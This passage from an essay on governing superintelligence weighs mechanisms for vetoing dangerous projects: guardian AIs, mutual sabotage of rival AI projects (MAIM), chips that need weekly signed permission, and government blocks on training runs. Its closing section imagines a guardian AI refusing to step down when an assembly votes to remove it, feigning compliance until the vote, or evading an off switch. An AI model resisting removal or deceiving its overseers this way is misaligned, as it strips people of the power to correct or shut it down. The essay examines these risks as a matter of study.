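Having many guardians does not necessarily prevent a singleton. Bostrom describes a future in which all advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values. Those values, together with everyone who held them, would be an "agency" in his broad sense. By that standard, a thousand guardians with identical goals could be one agency even if they had separate owners and never communicated.

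Bostrom counts a shared code as a singleton only if it coordinates the world's behaviour closely. One common prohibition probably isn't enough, because guardians that agree only on preventing extinction might serve rival governments and work against one another on everything else.

How they handle disagreement is more revealing. Suppose half of them put the risk from the probes at one in 100,000 and the rest put it at one in ten million. If they vote and all enforce the result, they share a procedure for making final decisions, as Nozick's linked protection companies do. If they have no such procedure, they may fight, or the probes may leave while they argue. The world then has several powers at the top but no reliable veto over the launch.

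Independent guardians could still stop an engineered plague, because all of them would recognise it as a catastrophe. They could therefore provide much of the protection people want without forming a single agency. They can't do this in cases where reasonable judges disagree, because any method that guarantees a decision also puts something above the individual guardians.

### Mutual sabotage

Governments could also block superintelligence without any guardian AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) under the name mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence. It might secretly corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the building. The reasoning, which Hendrycks and Khoja restate in *AI Deterrence Is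 Our Best Option* (2025), is that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

If MAIM worked, it would prevent two kinds of singleton. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a state with superintelligence could replace today's system of independent states with a hierarchy, and that an AI which escaped its makers could itself end up at the top. Under MAIM, no state is above the others, and a state that ignores a warning risks an attack.

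*On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* doubts that the threat would work. For it to work, each state would have to believe that its rival took superintelligence seriously and would attack, and that the attack would succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it judged, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at the RAND think tank, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states cannot easily see how far their rivals have got.

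Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence is still the best option if states take steps to stabilise it. The original proposal includes putting data centres far from cities, distinguishing clearly between acceptable and threatening projects, and using AI to help with inspections. These measures should make accidental escalation less likely, but they need the cooperation of governments that have much to gain from cheating.

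Even if MAIM works at first, it will be hard to sustain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says a project's security must be strong enough to keep its technology away from terrorists and other private groups, but weak enough for rival governments to observe the project and sabotage it. Better security could prevent rivals from doing either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the systems behind AI more resilient. That might make an attack less tempting, but it would also leave rivals less able to stop a dangerous project.

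States could use similar threats against the assembly's probes, since launch sites are large and easy to find. But a state would attack only if it objected to the launch, so if every government made the same mistake about vacuum decay, none would stop the launch.

### Chips that need regular permission

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described a way to build a veto into hardware. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would contain a secure component that let them keep running only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, signed a permission every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers could not switch off one country's machines and leave another's running. Buterin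 said he would choose this if convinced that the world needed something stronger than legal liability rules.

A body that withholds its consent needs no army to enforce its refusal, because the chips stop by themselves without its signature. Refusing changes the existing situation instead of preserving it, so a signer could demand concessions in return for its weekly signature. A body could also stop the chips by mistake. If each of the three bodies accidentally failed to sign once in 1,000 weeks, the chance of an unnecessary worldwide shutdown in any given year would be about 14 per cent.

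A designer could run the guardian AI on such chips. It would then have a weekly sunset clause, which people could enforce by doing nothing. Any one signer could remove the AI, whereas under Neyman's rule one power can keep it in office. Suppose each of the three bodies has an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting the guardian gone. Removal would then happen in about 0.8 per cent of cases if it required all three bodies, 10 per cent if it required two, and 49 per cent if it required only one.

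The method works only while the guardian can't get other chips. An AI with its own robots and factories could make some, so people would have to keep control of chip production. They would also have to protect the signers, because anyone who wanted to launch the probes would only need to bribe or threaten one of them.

### Governments that block training runs

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a veto that existing institutions could hold. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, and opposes a general pause. But he wants the government to be able to block the release of advanced models, and also their training or use inside a company, if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that officials would have to follow a well-defined process, to avoid "arbitrary,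 secretive judgement calls". Amodei also suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve later ones. An agency could extend this period.

If a law gives an agency the veto, courts can review the agency's decisions, Congress can change the law, and a company that disobeys faces fines or prosecution. But the president could veto the bill before it becomes law. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes. Congress could override a presidential veto with two-thirds of the votes in each house.

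In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) agrees that the government should have the power to block training and releases. He thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is still too weak, but he would rather the government make them than let companies weigh the public's safety against their own interests. A government that trained its own superintelligence would have the same conflict of interest.

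A national veto also applies only within one country. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks it will take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one in MIRI's draft treaty, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Its restrictions would last until AI development could continue without the risks that justified them. This condition makes more sense than a fixed end date, but the members would still have to agree on when it had been met.

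The United States may already have used this kind of power. The commentator Parekh (2026) writes in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. Officials who can lift a ban that quickly can correct a mistake, but they can also give in to pressure.

### The blocked launch under two designs

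Suppose the assembly passes the plan again, by 95 to 5, a year after the guardian AI blocked the probes. The outcome depends on how people can remove the AI.

Under the first design, only a consensus of five major powers can retire the AI. If four agree but the fifth refuses because it has few rockets and expects to get little of the galaxy, the probes stay on the ground. One government's interests may keep them there for centuries.

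Under the second design, the guardian runs on chips that need regular permission from the assembly. The assembly can end the guardian's power with two votes held 20 years apart, each needing a two-thirds majority. The majority of 95 begins the 20-year wait. During the wait, physicists test the AI's warning and the AI argues its case. If the second vote is 70 to 30, it passes, so the chips stop and the probes leave.

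If the AI is right that the probes will cause vacuum decay, the first design saves everyone, while under the second everyone dies 20 years later. If the AI is wrong, the first design may keep the galaxy closed indefinitely, while the second delays the probes by 20 years, which matters little in a galaxy that will last for billions of years.

The delay protects people against a sudden change of mood. Suppose that in any year there is a 1 in 200 chance of a rash two-thirds majority for removing the AI. If one vote were enough, people would almost certainly remove it rashly at some point in 1,000 years. If the second vote is also required and the two votes are independent, the chance falls to between 2 and 3 per cent. The delay does not protect against a mistake that most people still believe 20 years later.

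### Would an aligned AI step down?

These two designs show why a veto can't be both fully permanent and removable. If people can remove the AI, a mistaken or malicious majority can end its protection just when they need it most. Without that power, people must rely only on the AI's goodwill to keep it within its limits.

A supporter might try to avoid this choice by proposing an AI that nobody can overpower but that always steps down when people properly ask it to. It would resist terrorists and coups but respect a considered decision by humanity. Neyman wants the night watchman to behave this way.

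But suppose the assembly follows the procedure perfectly, and everyone knows it wants to remove the AI in order to launch the probes. The AI thinks the launch has a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything. If its first priority is to prevent catastrophe, it will stay. If its first priority is to respect the procedure, it will go, and its veto will only have postponed the launch. A designer has to choose between these priorities even if the AI is well aligned, because good alignment only makes the AI follow whichever priority the designer chose.

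The AI must also judge whether the request is proper. Almost every political campaign contains some manipulation, so the AI could honestly conclude that a vote against it was unfair. People would also have to trust that it would leave before they had seen it do so, and an AI that meant to stay could behave the same way until the day of the vote.

People could reduce this dependence by keeping a working off switch. An AI that would step down anyway loses little by accepting one. Its best objection is that a small group might seize the switch, but people can answer much of this by dividing control among several independent bodies. If the AI still rejected every such arrangement, they would have good reason to doubt its promise. Accepting one would be weaker evidence that the promise was sincere, because a superintelligence might expect to find a way around the switch.
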